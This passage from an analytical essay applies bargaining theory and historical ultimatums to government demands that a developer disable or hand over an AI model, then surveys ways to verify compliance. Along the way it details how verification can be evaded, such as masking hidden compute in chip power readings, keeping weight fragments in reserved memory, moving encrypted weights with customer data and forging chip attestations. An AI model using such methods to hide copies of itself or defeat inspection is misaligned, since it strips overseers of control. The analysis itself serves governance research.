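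The main reply is that the pattern in the data is too strange to take at face value. A critic writing on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, pointed out that the data would make military weakness "a key asset in coercive diplomacy" and would mean that threats work better against nuclear-armed states than against others. Selection might explain both results. A weak state is unlikely to threaten a strong one unless it is asking for little or has good reason to expect success, while a strong state can risk making threats that may fail. Sechser himself warns that these simple comparisons are no substitute for a fuller analysis, and he cites a study that found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often.

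Chamberlain explains American failures differently. She argues that drones, contractors and a volunteer army have made it so easy for the United States to use force that threatening to do so no longer signals much determination. Sechser objects that nobody should doubt a threat that is easy to carry out. In his view, targets know that the United States will bomb them but doubt that it will fight a long ground war. In 2011, for instance, President Obama announced that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Gadhafi could see that the threat did not include a ground war.

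Sechser's evidence is good enough to show that overwhelming strength does not guarantee compliance. It is too weak to show that strength causes refusal.

### Three ultimatums

| | Serbia, 1914 | Cuba, 1962 | Iran, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | Ten measures against anti-Austrian activity | Removal of Soviet missiles | A nuclear agreement, and later an end to all uranium enrichment |
| Time allowed | 48 hours | About a day, set in private | 60 days |
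| Assurance | No promise that compliance would end the dispute | A pledge not to invade Cuba, and a secret promise about missiles in Turkey | The prospect of sanctions relief |
| Reply | Acceptance of most demands | Acceptance | Talks, but no end to enrichment |
| Outcome | War | Settlement | Israeli and American attacks |

Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the assassination of the heir to its throne in June 1914. On July 7 most of its ministers agreed to make demands so far-reaching that Serbia would almost certainly refuse. Sechser uses the resulting note as his example of a threat its makers hoped would be rejected so that they could justify a war.

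The Austrian envoy delivered the ultimatum to Serbia at 6 p.m. on July 23, 1914. His government had waited until the French president was leaving Russia, which made it harder for France and Russia to agree on a response. Russia asked for an extension, and Austria-Hungary refused. On July 26, the day after the deadline, Britain proposed a conference of the powers.

Serbia replied minutes before the deadline. It accepted most of the demands, some with reservations, but refused to let Austrian officials take part in a criminal inquiry in Serbia. Historians disagree about how much it really conceded. Serbia had also ordered its army that afternoon to mobilise, so it evidently doubted that its answer would be enough. The Austro-Hungarian envoy looked through the reply, broke off relations and left on the 6:30 train. The German emperor read the reply on July 28 and thought it removed every reason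 for war, but Austria-Hungary declared war that same day.

**Cuba.** On October 22, 1962, President Kennedy publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. He announced a naval blockade but set no deadline. On the evening of October 27, his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States needed an answer the next day. Robert Kennedy denied that this was an ultimatum, but it was at least a tacit one on George's scale.

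The Soviet government had asked the United States that day to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy told the ambassador that they would be gone within months, as long as Moscow kept the promise secret. The president had also offered to pledge publicly not to invade Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced on October 28 that the Soviet missiles would be withdrawn from Cuba.

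Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* says Kennedy's demand left little room for a counteroffer. That is a fair description of the public demand, but in private Kennedy accepted much of a Soviet counteroffer. It is uncertain how much this mattered, because Khrushchev seems to have been ready to settle for the no-invasion pledge before he heard about the secret promise on Turkey. The promise still shows how far Kennedy was willing to go to avoid carrying out his threat.

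In March 2025 President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to propose a nuclear agreement, and press reports said the letter set a two-month deadline. At the end of the month Trump publicly threatened bombing if Iran did not make a deal. Iran refused to negotiate directly under threat but agreed to talks through Oman, which began on April 12.

The American demand changed during the talks. In April the US envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could continue enriching uranium to a low level, but a day later he said Iran had to stop enrichment. By May he was calling any enrichment a red line. Iran also had reason to distrust American assurances, because Trump had abandoned an earlier nuclear agreement in 2018.

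Israel attacked on June 13, two days before the next round of talks, and Trump remarked that it was day 61. On June 22 the United States bombed three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The dispute continued after the bombing because Iran restricted international inspectors, who could no longer account for its most highly enriched uranium.

Talks resumed in February 2026. On February 19 Trump gave Iran 10 to 15 days to reach an agreement, and nine days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. During the war that followed, Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, and then extended the deadline several times. The two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire on April 7, shortly before the last extension ran out. Sechser's dataset would leave out the Hormuz ultimatum, because he thinks threats between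 countries already at war work differently.

### What separated settlement from war

The length of the deadline does not explain these outcomes, since the shortest ended in a settlement and the longest in an attack. Kennedy's deadline was less abrupt than it looks because he set it after five days of letters, intermediaries and appeals from the United Nations, when both governments already knew roughly what a settlement would look like. In 1914 the time limit came with the demand, so mediators had only two days to learn what the dispute was about and propose a solution.

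The demanding side's aims seem to have mattered more. Austria-Hungary's ministers preferred a small war to a diplomatic success, so extra time would have helped only if someone had persuaded them otherwise. Kennedy wanted the missiles gone and cared less about how they were removed. The American aim in 2025 is harder to judge. Iran had insisted for two decades on its right to enrich uranium, so a demand to stop completely was likely to fail, but that does not prove that American officials wanted it to fail.

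A target usually cannot tell at the time whether a demand is sincere, which is why Sechser keeps insincere threats in his dataset. The target may learn something from how the other side responds to a partial acceptance. The Austrian envoy left Belgrade within half an hour of receiving Serbia's partial acceptance, while Kennedy privately accepted most of a proposal that he could not accept in public.

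Kennedy's televised demand in 1962 made it very hard for him to leave the missiles in Cuba, and that probably helped to convince Khrushchev. But Kennedy had not publicly ruled out any concession or set a date for an attack, so he could still trade and wait. He had even prepared a plan for the United Nations to propose the exchange of missiles openly if the secret promise failed.

Sechser's figures give little support to the theory that democracies make more believable threats because voters punish leaders who back down. Threats by democracies succeeded 40.0% of the time and threats by other states 42.1%. Trump's repeated extensions in the spring of 2026 also suggest that a leader can sometimes back away from a public deadline, though doing so may make the next target doubt that a new deadline is real.

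Even if Iran had trusted an American promise of restraint, it would still have needed to know what Israel would do, because Israel could act on its own. A target that faces several possible attackers needs an assurance that covers all of them, and the side making the demand may be unable to give one.

These three famous crises differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a single cause, and none of the counts above covers 1914. The crises are more useful for showing how an ultimatum can go wrong than for predicting how often one will.

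### Where the comparison with AI models is weak

Sechser's 41.4% success rate covers only threats of military force by one state against another, so it does not apply to a government that gives orders to a company. Neither confrontation with Anthropic would qualify.

A demand backed by force that a rival state shut down a model would fit his definition better. But more than half of the episodes he studied involved territory, and none of the historical cases concerned something its owner could copy in secret.

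Fey and Kenkel's model is limited by its assumption that nothing the two sides do while bargaining affects what each would gain or lose by fighting. In a dispute over an AI model, the target could use the talks to hide copies, move its computers or put the AI model to military use, any of which would make a later attack less effective. The demanding side would then have a reason to attack early, even if it might have reached an agreement by waiting. Fey and Kenkel exclude surprise attacks from their model for a similar reason.

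The Cuban settlement depended on a form of verification that may have no equivalent for AI. As Soviet ships carried the missiles home, their crews uncovered the cargo so that American aircraft could photograph it. The United States knew roughly how many missiles to look for, and each one photographed on a departing ship was one fewer in Cuba. A developer can show an inspector an erased disk, but a copy of the model may still be running elsewhere.

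## What happens when the demanding side cannot tell what the other side has or intends?

A government that issues an ultimatum over an AI model may not know whether the dangerous capability exists, what the target intends to do with it, or whether the target has complied.

The demanding side may struggle to establish even what a model can do. In June 2026, Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how much Amazon's jailbreak had exposed, although both could test the model. Outsiders know far less about a model that a developer has never released. Intentions are even harder to establish. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude, and no test of the current version could rule that out. The demanding side also cannot be sure that a developer has deleted a model, since copies can survive.

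Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, call information "hard" if inspectors can verify it and "soft" if they can't. Capability and compliance are hard information, at least in principle. Intentions are soft, and they can also change after an inspection. So if a government mainly distrusts a developer's motives, even a thorough inspection will not resolve its doubts.

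### Two ways for rational sides to end up fighting

War harms both sides, so two sides that agree about its likely outcome should be able to settle on something close to that outcome and avoid that harm. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. In his example, two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from fighting, and both would prefer any split that gives each between $30 and $70. If each is sure it would win, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

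Each side has a reason not to correct such a disagreement by sharing what it knows, because it can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. Fearon shows that if a side loses nothing by making a statement, the side hearing it will generally make the same demand whatever the statement is. If some statement reliably led to a milder demand, every target would make it, including those that didn't mean it. In July 1914, Germany's secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and the warning had little effect. A developer that denies having a secret model has the same difficulty, because a developer that had one would deny it too.

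Sometimes a state can't convince a rival of its strength without losing some of its advantage. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had good intelligence and an effective plan of attack, but explaining the plan to Russia might have ruined it. A state with a powerful hacking model would face a similar choice, since a convincing demonstration would show its rival what to defend against.

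In Fearon's other explanation for war, two states can fight even when neither has secrets. Suppose they divide something worth 100 each year for two years, and a war in the first year would settle who gets it in both. One state has a 70% chance of winning now, but its rival is about to gain a capability that will cut that chance to 20%. Each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins.

For the declining state, fighting now is worth 140 − 20 = 120. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. Fighting next year would be worth only 20 − 20 = 0 to the declining state, so the rival could then take everything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100, and the declining state attacks. Both would do better by splitting each year's 100 into 70 for the declining state and 30 for its rival, which would give them totals of 140 and 60, compared with 120 and 40 from war. But nobody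 can hold the rival to that split once it is stronger.

Better intelligence would not help here, because the problem is that the rising state will have reason to break its promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, but especially this commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI.

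Fearon's suggested solution is for the rising state to give up or limit the source of its new strength. Transferring a model to a custodian might achieve this. But handing it to the demanding side would prevent one shift in power by causing another, and the target would then worry about what its stronger rival might demand next. Finland had the same worry when Stalin made demands of it in 1939.

Fearon was describing what could go wrong between fully rational leaders, but he doubted that real leaders always reason this way. He knew of no clear case in which a government in a crisis took its opponent's firmness as a sign that its own chances of winning a war were lower. Governments often revise their view of how determined an opponent is, however. A developer that stands firm may persuade officials that it is determined without changing their minds about what its model can do.

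### When suspicion is enough to attack

In Fearon's example, the rival grows stronger whatever anyone does. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rivals could see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war would deter the state from making it, and peace would hold. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapon first and present it as an accomplished fact. Because its rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence of a weapons programme.

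An invented example shows how this could happen over an AI model. A government thinks there is a 60% chance that a target has a hidden model. It would count a hidden model as a loss of 100 and an attack, which would certainly destroy the model, as a loss of 40. It therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of a hidden model is above 40%. It first sends inspectors, who have a 50% chance of finding a hidden model if there is one and never report one that isn't there.

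The inspectors find nothing. In 100 such disputes, 60 targets would have a hidden model, and the inspectors would catch 30 of them. The other 70 targets would get clean reports, 30 of which would be wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a hidden model from 60% to 30/70, or about 43%. This is still above the 40% threshold for attacking, so the government attacks, even though the target more likely than not has no hidden model.

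| Chance that inspectors find a hidden model | Chance that one exists if they find nothing | Decision if an attack costs 40 | Decision if an attack costs 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No inspection | 60% | Attack | Attack |
| 50% | 43% | Attack | Attack |
| 80% | 23% | Hold back | Attack |

The weaker inspection doesn't help an innocent target, because the government makes the same decision even after a clean report. If attacking lowers the government's payoff by 40, inspectors would need to find a hidden model more than about 56% of the time for a clean report to change that decision.

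The last column illustrates Debs and Monteiro's finding that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming. A government that would lose little by attacking needs less evidence to justify it. If targets know how much suspicion will trigger an attack, they will hide models only about as often as they can without provoking one, and the government's suspicion after a clean report should settle near the trigger. If the government attacks once it sees a 20% chance that a model is hidden, roughly four out of five attacks that follow a clean report would hit a target with nothing hidden.

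Ease of copying, however, makes an attack less worthwhile. If an attack had only an 80% chance of destroying every copy, then after the weaker inspection it would prevent an average loss of 34 at a cost of 40, and the government would do better not to attack. A government that overestimates its chance of destroying every copy might attack anyway.

The result also depends heavily on the 60% starting figure. An adviser who started from 50% would put the chance at 33% after the same clean report and recommend holding back. For a secret AI model there may be no good way to decide which starting figure is right, so two reasonable advisers could read the same report and disagree about whether to attack.

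### Why a weak state may prefer doubt

Baliga and Sjöström describe conditions in which an innocent target has reason not to welcome inspectors. In their model, a small power decides whether to invest in advanced weapons, and a big power then decides whether to attack. The big power's leader may be a hawk, who would attack in any case, a dove, who never would, or an opportunist, who would attack a defenceless country but would prefer not to attack an armed one. The model assumes that inspectors make no mistakes and cost almost nothing.

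If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power is exposed to an opportunistic opponent, which gives it a strong reason to arm. If it refuses inspection, the opponent may hold back in case it has weapons, and it can save the cost of arming. Under some conditions, this doubt leaves both countries better off. A state that does have weapons may also keep quiet, because revealing them could make it look like the sort of government that would share them with terrorists.

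In the model, demanding inspections makes the small power more likely to arm, even when the inspections are perfect and nearly free, because the big power can't promise to spare a country that its inspectors find unarmed. Ambiguity has a drawback too, because an opportunist will sometimes attack a country that turns out to be armed.

The attacker in *Known Unknowns* fears that the target is arming, while Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist hopes that it is unarmed. Proof that the target is neither armed nor arming would reassure the first and encourage the second to attack. A company dealing with its own government mostly needs to reassure it, since officials have little reason to punish a developer for lacking a dangerous model. The company might still be vague about its unreleased models to impress investors or worry competitors. A state with several rivals may need to reassure one while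 frightening another.

### Iraq, 2003

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to declare and destroy them. Iraq destroyed much of its stock in secret that summer and kept poor records. It also lied about its programmes for years. It did not admit that it had loaded biological agents into weapons until August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan. When Iraq later said truthfully that it had no stockpiles, other governments had good reason to think that inspectors could miss things.

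In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and 30 days to declare everything it had. Inspectors returned late that month, and Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages. The inspectors found no stockpiles. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council that Iraq had not accounted for many of its old weapons. He warned against concluding that the weapons still existed, but could not rule it out.

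Iraqi officials then tried to prove that they had disposed of weapons 12 years earlier. They dug up the remains of bombs and proposed testing the soil where they said they had dumped anthrax. Blix replied that even a precise measurement would be open to interpretation.

Iraq could visibly meet one demand. The inspectors found that its Al Samoud 2 missiles could fly further than the 150 kilometres the UN allowed, and in March 2003 Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under supervision. On March 7 Blix said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years. Ten days later President George W. Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq.

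This ultimatum required Saddam to leave, which anyone could have verified, and no longer required proof that weapons did not exist. But complying meant giving up power, and the White House said that American forces would enter Iraq even if he left. Bombing began about an hour and a half after the deadline. American-led teams searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles, only some munitions from before 1991.

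Saddam could have done more to remove the doubt about Iraq's weapons earlier. According to an American military study that Baliga and Sjöström cite, he told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. But he "flatly rejected" a suggestion to make this clear to the world, because he thought it would encourage attacks by his enemies, including Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s. He also worried that inspectors would record where his other weapons were. Both fears were understandable, but the vagueness that might deter Iran also made the United States suspect that he was hiding weapons.

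Debs and Monteiro use the invasion of Iraq to illustrate their theory, and much of the case fits. The United States expected to win easily, could not see what Iraq was doing, and attacked without conclusive evidence. The theory works less well if American leaders would have invaded whatever the evidence showed. Removing Saddam had been official US policy since 1998, and Bush's final demand was about Saddam's rule. Better evidence might then have made the war harder to justify without preventing it. Iraq clearly could not prove that it had no banned weapons, but historians still disagree about how much the weapons mattered, so it is uncertain whether proof would have stopped the war.

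### Syria, 2013

Syria did have chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility. Under American and Russian pressure, and to avert air strikes, it then agreed to disclose and hand over its stockpile, as Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports.

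The US-Russian plan gave Syria a week to list its chemical weapons and until mid-2014 to get rid of them. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Ships took the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carried out the inspections, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list.

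Syria's list was wrong. The OPCW's report in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 August 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025) describes 26 issues that inspectors had raised since 2014, of which they had resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might be connected with chemical weapons.

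Assad's forces also kept using chemical weapons. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that they attacked civilians with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and with chlorine in Douma in 2018, and that the United States responded to both attacks with air strikes. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, so even a complete surrender of the stockpile would not have prevented the second attack.

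Inspectors found undeclared weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government wanted to help but told the OPCW that it did not know what its predecessor had left undeclared. It took an OPCW team until May 2026 to find a significant amount of undeclared material, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. Russia's delegate at the UN complained that the OPCW was assigning blame before investigating properly.

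In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had seen destroyed since 2014, according to the UN disarmament chief's briefing to the Security Council in *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026). The search continues, and it shows how slow this work is even when the government has opened its sites and archives.

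Defence24 concludes that the 2013 process reduced international pressure on Syria without producing full transparency. That is fair, but the deal also took about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents away from a government willing to use them, which air strikes could not have done safely. The threat worked on the weapons Syria declared, but inspectors could not tell how much it had left out.

### An innocent target has nothing to hand over

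Syria avoided an attack in 2013 even though it kept part of its large chemical arsenal, while the United States invaded Iraq, which had no such arsenal. The cases differ in many ways unrelated to inspections, such as Russia's protection of Syria and the reluctance of most American politicians in 2013 to start another war in the Middle East. But it also helped that Syria had something to give up. Shiploads of chemicals were good evidence of cooperation, and they allowed American officials to say that their threat had succeeded. Iraq could offer only paperwork, excavated scrap and missiles that were never the main issue.

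A developer accused of keeping a secret model could face the same problem. If it has two secret models, it can delete one in front of witnesses and keep the other, but if it has none, it can only deny the accusation.

An innocent developer doesn't have the model it is told to disable or hand over, so raising the penalty won't make it comply. A higher penalty might make the developer desperate enough to hand over an ordinary model and describe it as the secret one, which would seem to confirm the demanding side's false suspicion.

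Refusing inspectors makes a developer look guiltier, even if it has good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or its customers' data. Suppose that nine out of ten guilty developers would refuse an inspection, but only three out of ten innocent ones would. A government that was 60% confident of a developer's guilt should raise that to about 82% after a refusal, even if the developer is in fact innocent and was only being careful.

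### What can reduce the doubt?

**Inspection** protects an innocent target only if a clean report can change the decision. The demanding side could write down, before the inspectors arrive, where they will look and what result would lead it to hold back. If it can't name such a result, the target has little reason to let anyone in. The inspectors also need a way to protect legitimate secrets, or the target will fear them for the same reason Saddam did. Whether inspectors have the technical means to check for a hidden AI model is a separate problem.

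Costly signals are harder to use than they seem. Fearon discusses signals of resolve, such as mobilising troops, and warns that they can increase the risk of war. A suspected developer has to signal innocence instead, by doing something that would cost a guilty developer more. For example, it might deposit a bond that it would forfeit if a hidden model turned up.

A bond makes a good inspection more useful but can't replace it. Suppose a developer forfeits a bond of 50 if inspectors find a hidden model, and the model is worth 30 to the developer. If inspectors find hidden models half the time, a developer hiding one expects to forfeit 25, so it will post the bond and keep the model. If inspectors find them 80% of the time, it expects to forfeit 40 and would rather give the model up. An innocent developer loses nothing in either case, as long as it can trust whoever holds the money.

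Signals about intentions may work better if the demanding side keeps some pressure on. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one shares its interests. If the declining state adopts limited containment, short of war, the rising state has less to gain by pretending to be friendly, so its cooperation is a more believable sign of good intentions. In the model, this can avert a preventive war even when power is shifting a great deal. A government might similarly keep some restrictions on a developer while it learns more, instead of choosing between full trust and an attack.

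A longer deadline gives inspectors time for a second look. In the invented example, if two inspections that each find a hidden model half the time both found nothing, the chance that one exists would fall from 60% to 27%, and the government would not attack. This works only if the inspections can fail for different reasons. If a copy is in another country, searching the same data centre twice will not find it. The danger may also grow while the inspectors work. If the expected harm from a hidden model rose from 100 to 150, a 27% chance would mean an average loss of 41, and the government would again prefer to attack. Extra time was probably worth more in Iraq, where inspectors were on the ground and had found no stockpiles.

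The most promising change for an innocent target is to limit the demand to things that both sides can observe. For example, anyone can check whether a company has withdrawn a model from sale by trying to use it. Since nobody can prove that no secret copy exists anywhere, a government could instead ask a developer to open certain data centres by Friday and turn over specific records, which an innocent developer can do on time.

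This leaves some of the danger in place, as Syria's false declaration did, so the demanding side would need to keep inspecting after the deadline and accept that it might still be wrong. With the better inspection in the example, a government that holds back after a clean report will have missed a hidden model nearly one time in four. The demanding side also has to be willing to stop once the target has complied. Iraq was still destroying its missiles when Bush issued his ultimatum.

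## Can a developer prove that a model has been disabled or handed over?

A government that intends to stop pressing a developer once it complies needs a way to verify compliance. It cannot rely on counting models as they leave a country, the way the United States used aircraft to count missiles leaving Cuba, because destroying or sending one copy of the weights leaves any other copies intact.

Copying is also quick. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. A weight usually takes up one or two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes. Regular data-centre links carry 400 gigabits per second, according to *Memory Wipes* (samdorey),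 a post from the engineering firm Amodo Design. At that speed, a one-terabyte file takes 20 seconds to move and a two-terabyte file takes 40. In the 90 minutes that Anthropic had in June 2026, one link could in principle have carried 135 copies of the larger file.

Portable drives are slower. A one-terabyte drive that Amodo tested took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill, so an employee who started copying at the time of the June call would have missed the deadline by about five minutes. Copying half the file to each of two such drives at the same time would have let the employee finish well before the deadline.

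A developer can therefore prove things about a particular machine or building, but the claim that no copy exists covers every machine anywhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. One hidden copy would disprove the claim, and no number of clean searches can fully establish it.

### Switching a model off

Outsiders can confirm in a minute or two that public access to a model has closed, but they cannot check any other part of a shutdown without the developer's help. Closed access does not show whether the company's own staff still use the model or whether a copy remains in storage. A stored copy needs no chips and draws no power that would reveal it.

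Inspectors can learn more if the developer cuts the electricity to its AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that chips drawing no power cannot contribute to a violation. But they would reserve power cuts for emergencies, since the same chips may support valuable or critical services. A company told to disable one model out of several would probably leave the chips on and say they were idle or being used for something else.

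A power meter provides weak evidence that a model has been disabled or handed over. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the power draw of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. The energy that a calculation needs depends on the format and values of its numbers, so a cheater can choose calculations that use less energy. Idle power also varies. The idle chip drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy work. An owner could let a chip cool, run hidden work on it, and tell an inspector that it was drawing extra power only because it was still warm from earlier use.

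By their figures, the gap between the lowest and highest idle readings is 41.2 watts after an allowance for meter error. A hidden calculation uses at least about 0.51 trillionths of a joule, so the gap could power about 81 trillion calculations per second. The chip's peak speed in a common format is 312 trillion, so an "idle" chip might be running at about a quarter of its normal capacity without the meter revealing it. This is a deliberately pessimistic bound, and a real cheater might manage less.

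### Wiping a machine

When a developer deletes a file, an inspector normally has only the developer's word that it is gone. A proof of secure erasure gives better evidence. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a procedure in which a verifier seeks evidence that a device erased its memory while the procedure was running.

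The verifier has the developer fill the device with random-looking data, then asks for pieces from random locations, with a strict time limit on each answer. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that holds all of it has no room for anything else.

Suppose a machine can store 20 terabytes and the developer secretly keeps a one-terabyte model on it. The developer then has to leave out 5% of the random data. Each request has a 5% chance of landing on a missing piece, so the developer's chance of escaping detection after 100 requests is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

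The developer could try to cheat by fetching the missing pieces from another machine. Earlier procedures depended on the device having no outside help. Bursuc and colleagues proved that theirs work even when another machine helps, as long as the connection to it is slow enough for the time limit to expose the cheating.

Another way to cheat is to recalculate missing pieces on demand. To prevent this, Amodo's engineers generate the data on the device itself, in a chain where each value depends on earlier ones. They assumed a time limit of one millisecond, in which their processor could do about 40,900 steps of the calculation. They built the chain so that recovering a missing value takes at least 65,536 steps.

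From tests on Nvidia's H200 chips, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray, a newer and larger unit, would take 43 minutes. Wiping its disks too could bring the total to more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply during long writes.

This method has gaps even at a single site. The developer has to wipe every connected machine at the same time, or it could move the weights from one to the next. Each machine also needs a little memory for its operating system and drivers, which Amodo hopes to keep below one gibibyte. That is about a thousandth of the size of a large model, so a thousand machines could together hold the whole model in that space. And a company with customers must move their files elsewhere before the wipe, and encrypted weights could be moved along with them.

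A successful wipe therefore shows that specific machines held no copy at a specific time. This is useful if the government knows which machines ran the model, but much less so if it suspects there is a copy elsewhere.

### Testing a model that changes hands

A government or custodian that receives a file will want to check that it contains the real model, not an older or deliberately weakened one. The simplest test uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash. In the MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests that rival states could agree to register hashes of every saved version of a model during and after training. If a developer has registered these hashes, the recipient can hash the delivered file and check for a match in minutes.

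Without a registered hash, the recipient has to compare the models' behaviour. It can give the delivered model questions that the original answered before the dispute and check whether the answers match. Even the same model can give different answers, because word selection is often partly random and different chips round numbers slightly differently. The recipient therefore needs the original settings, and either the same type of chip or software that forces identical results.

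Officials who might demand a handover should collect the model's answers while the service is still running, so that they can compare them with answers produced by the weights they receive. If a government has the model taken offline at once and asks for the weights a week later, there may be no suitable saved answers to compare.

A secret model is much harder to authenticate, since there are no public answers to compare its output with and probably no registered hash. If the delivered file is unimpressive, the government can't tell whether its suspicions were wrong or the developer sent the wrong file.

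None of these tests shows that the sender kept no copy of the model. A retained copy would be identical to the delivered one and would not affect the recipient's test results. To address this, the sender would also have to wipe its machines, which leaves gaps of its own.

### Watching the chips instead of the file

Nobody can use a model's weights without chips, and chips are easier to count than files. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore focus on how developers use their computers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

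In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider whistleblowing and interviews the closest to ready, and expect that states could get around the technical tools until researchers make substantial progress.

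These proposals mostly aim to detect large projects, such as training a new model, that use thousands of chips for months. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. The MIRI draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 could hold a one-terabyte model. They couldn't serve millions of customers, but they might be enough for a small team of hackers. Monitoring chips can therefore give a government fairly good assurance that a model isn't being used on a mass scale or trained further, but much less assurance that nobody is running a hidden copy on a few chips.

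**Signed hardware reports** would let an inspector check what a chip is running. The chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about its software, and the inspector can check the statement remotely. But an owner with enough skill and physical access may be able to forge it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that operators can reset or fake the usage counters on current chips, and that researchers have cheaply broken Nvidia's "confidential computing" mode. Nvidia says the mode's protection does not extend to advanced physical attacks.

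Monfared and colleagues tested a method that works even if the chip can't be trusted. The inspector places a block of data in the chip's fast memory and, at random moments, asks for a calculation that uses it. They treat a slow answer as an indicator, but not proof, that the owner has moved the block out to make room for something else.

A stronger tool, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. But MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* warns that the technique slows a model by several orders of magnitude, which rules it out for routine use.

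A simpler method is to limit the network so that chips communicate quickly within a group of, say, 128 but only slowly with anything outside it. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising near-term ways to rule out a large training run, because it needs only modest changes to existing equipment. It would not confirm a shutdown, since each group could still run a model that produces text, but it would make the weights harder to smuggle out. At 100 megabits per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to transfer instead of 20 seconds. The limit has to be in place before the demand arrives.

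Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal copies that no instrument would find. Baker and colleagues point out that how well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A company would need many accomplices to keep a large service running in secret, while a single administrator might be able to hide a file.

The table combines estimates from several sources. The estimates for registries, entrances and new chip hardware come from Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in November 2024 and assumed strong political support.

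| Tool | What it could show | Estimated time to set up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Whether insiders know of a violation | Relatively little preparation |
| Chip registry and inspectors' counts | Whether declared chips are where the owner says | Under 1 year |
| Network taps | What data entered and left a site | A few months for a demonstration device |
| Monitored data-centre entrances | Whether chips are coming or going | Under 2 years |
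| Secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | 1–2 years to develop, and another to install |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years |

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about verification. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that inspections have historically worked when a military technology was easy to tell apart from civilian ones and played little part in the economy. They think a state project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions. That may be right, but it doesn't help much with a model like Fable 5, a commercial product that ran on the same kinds of chips as many others.

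### What fits within a deadline

| Time available | What a government could plausibly verify | What it still would not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
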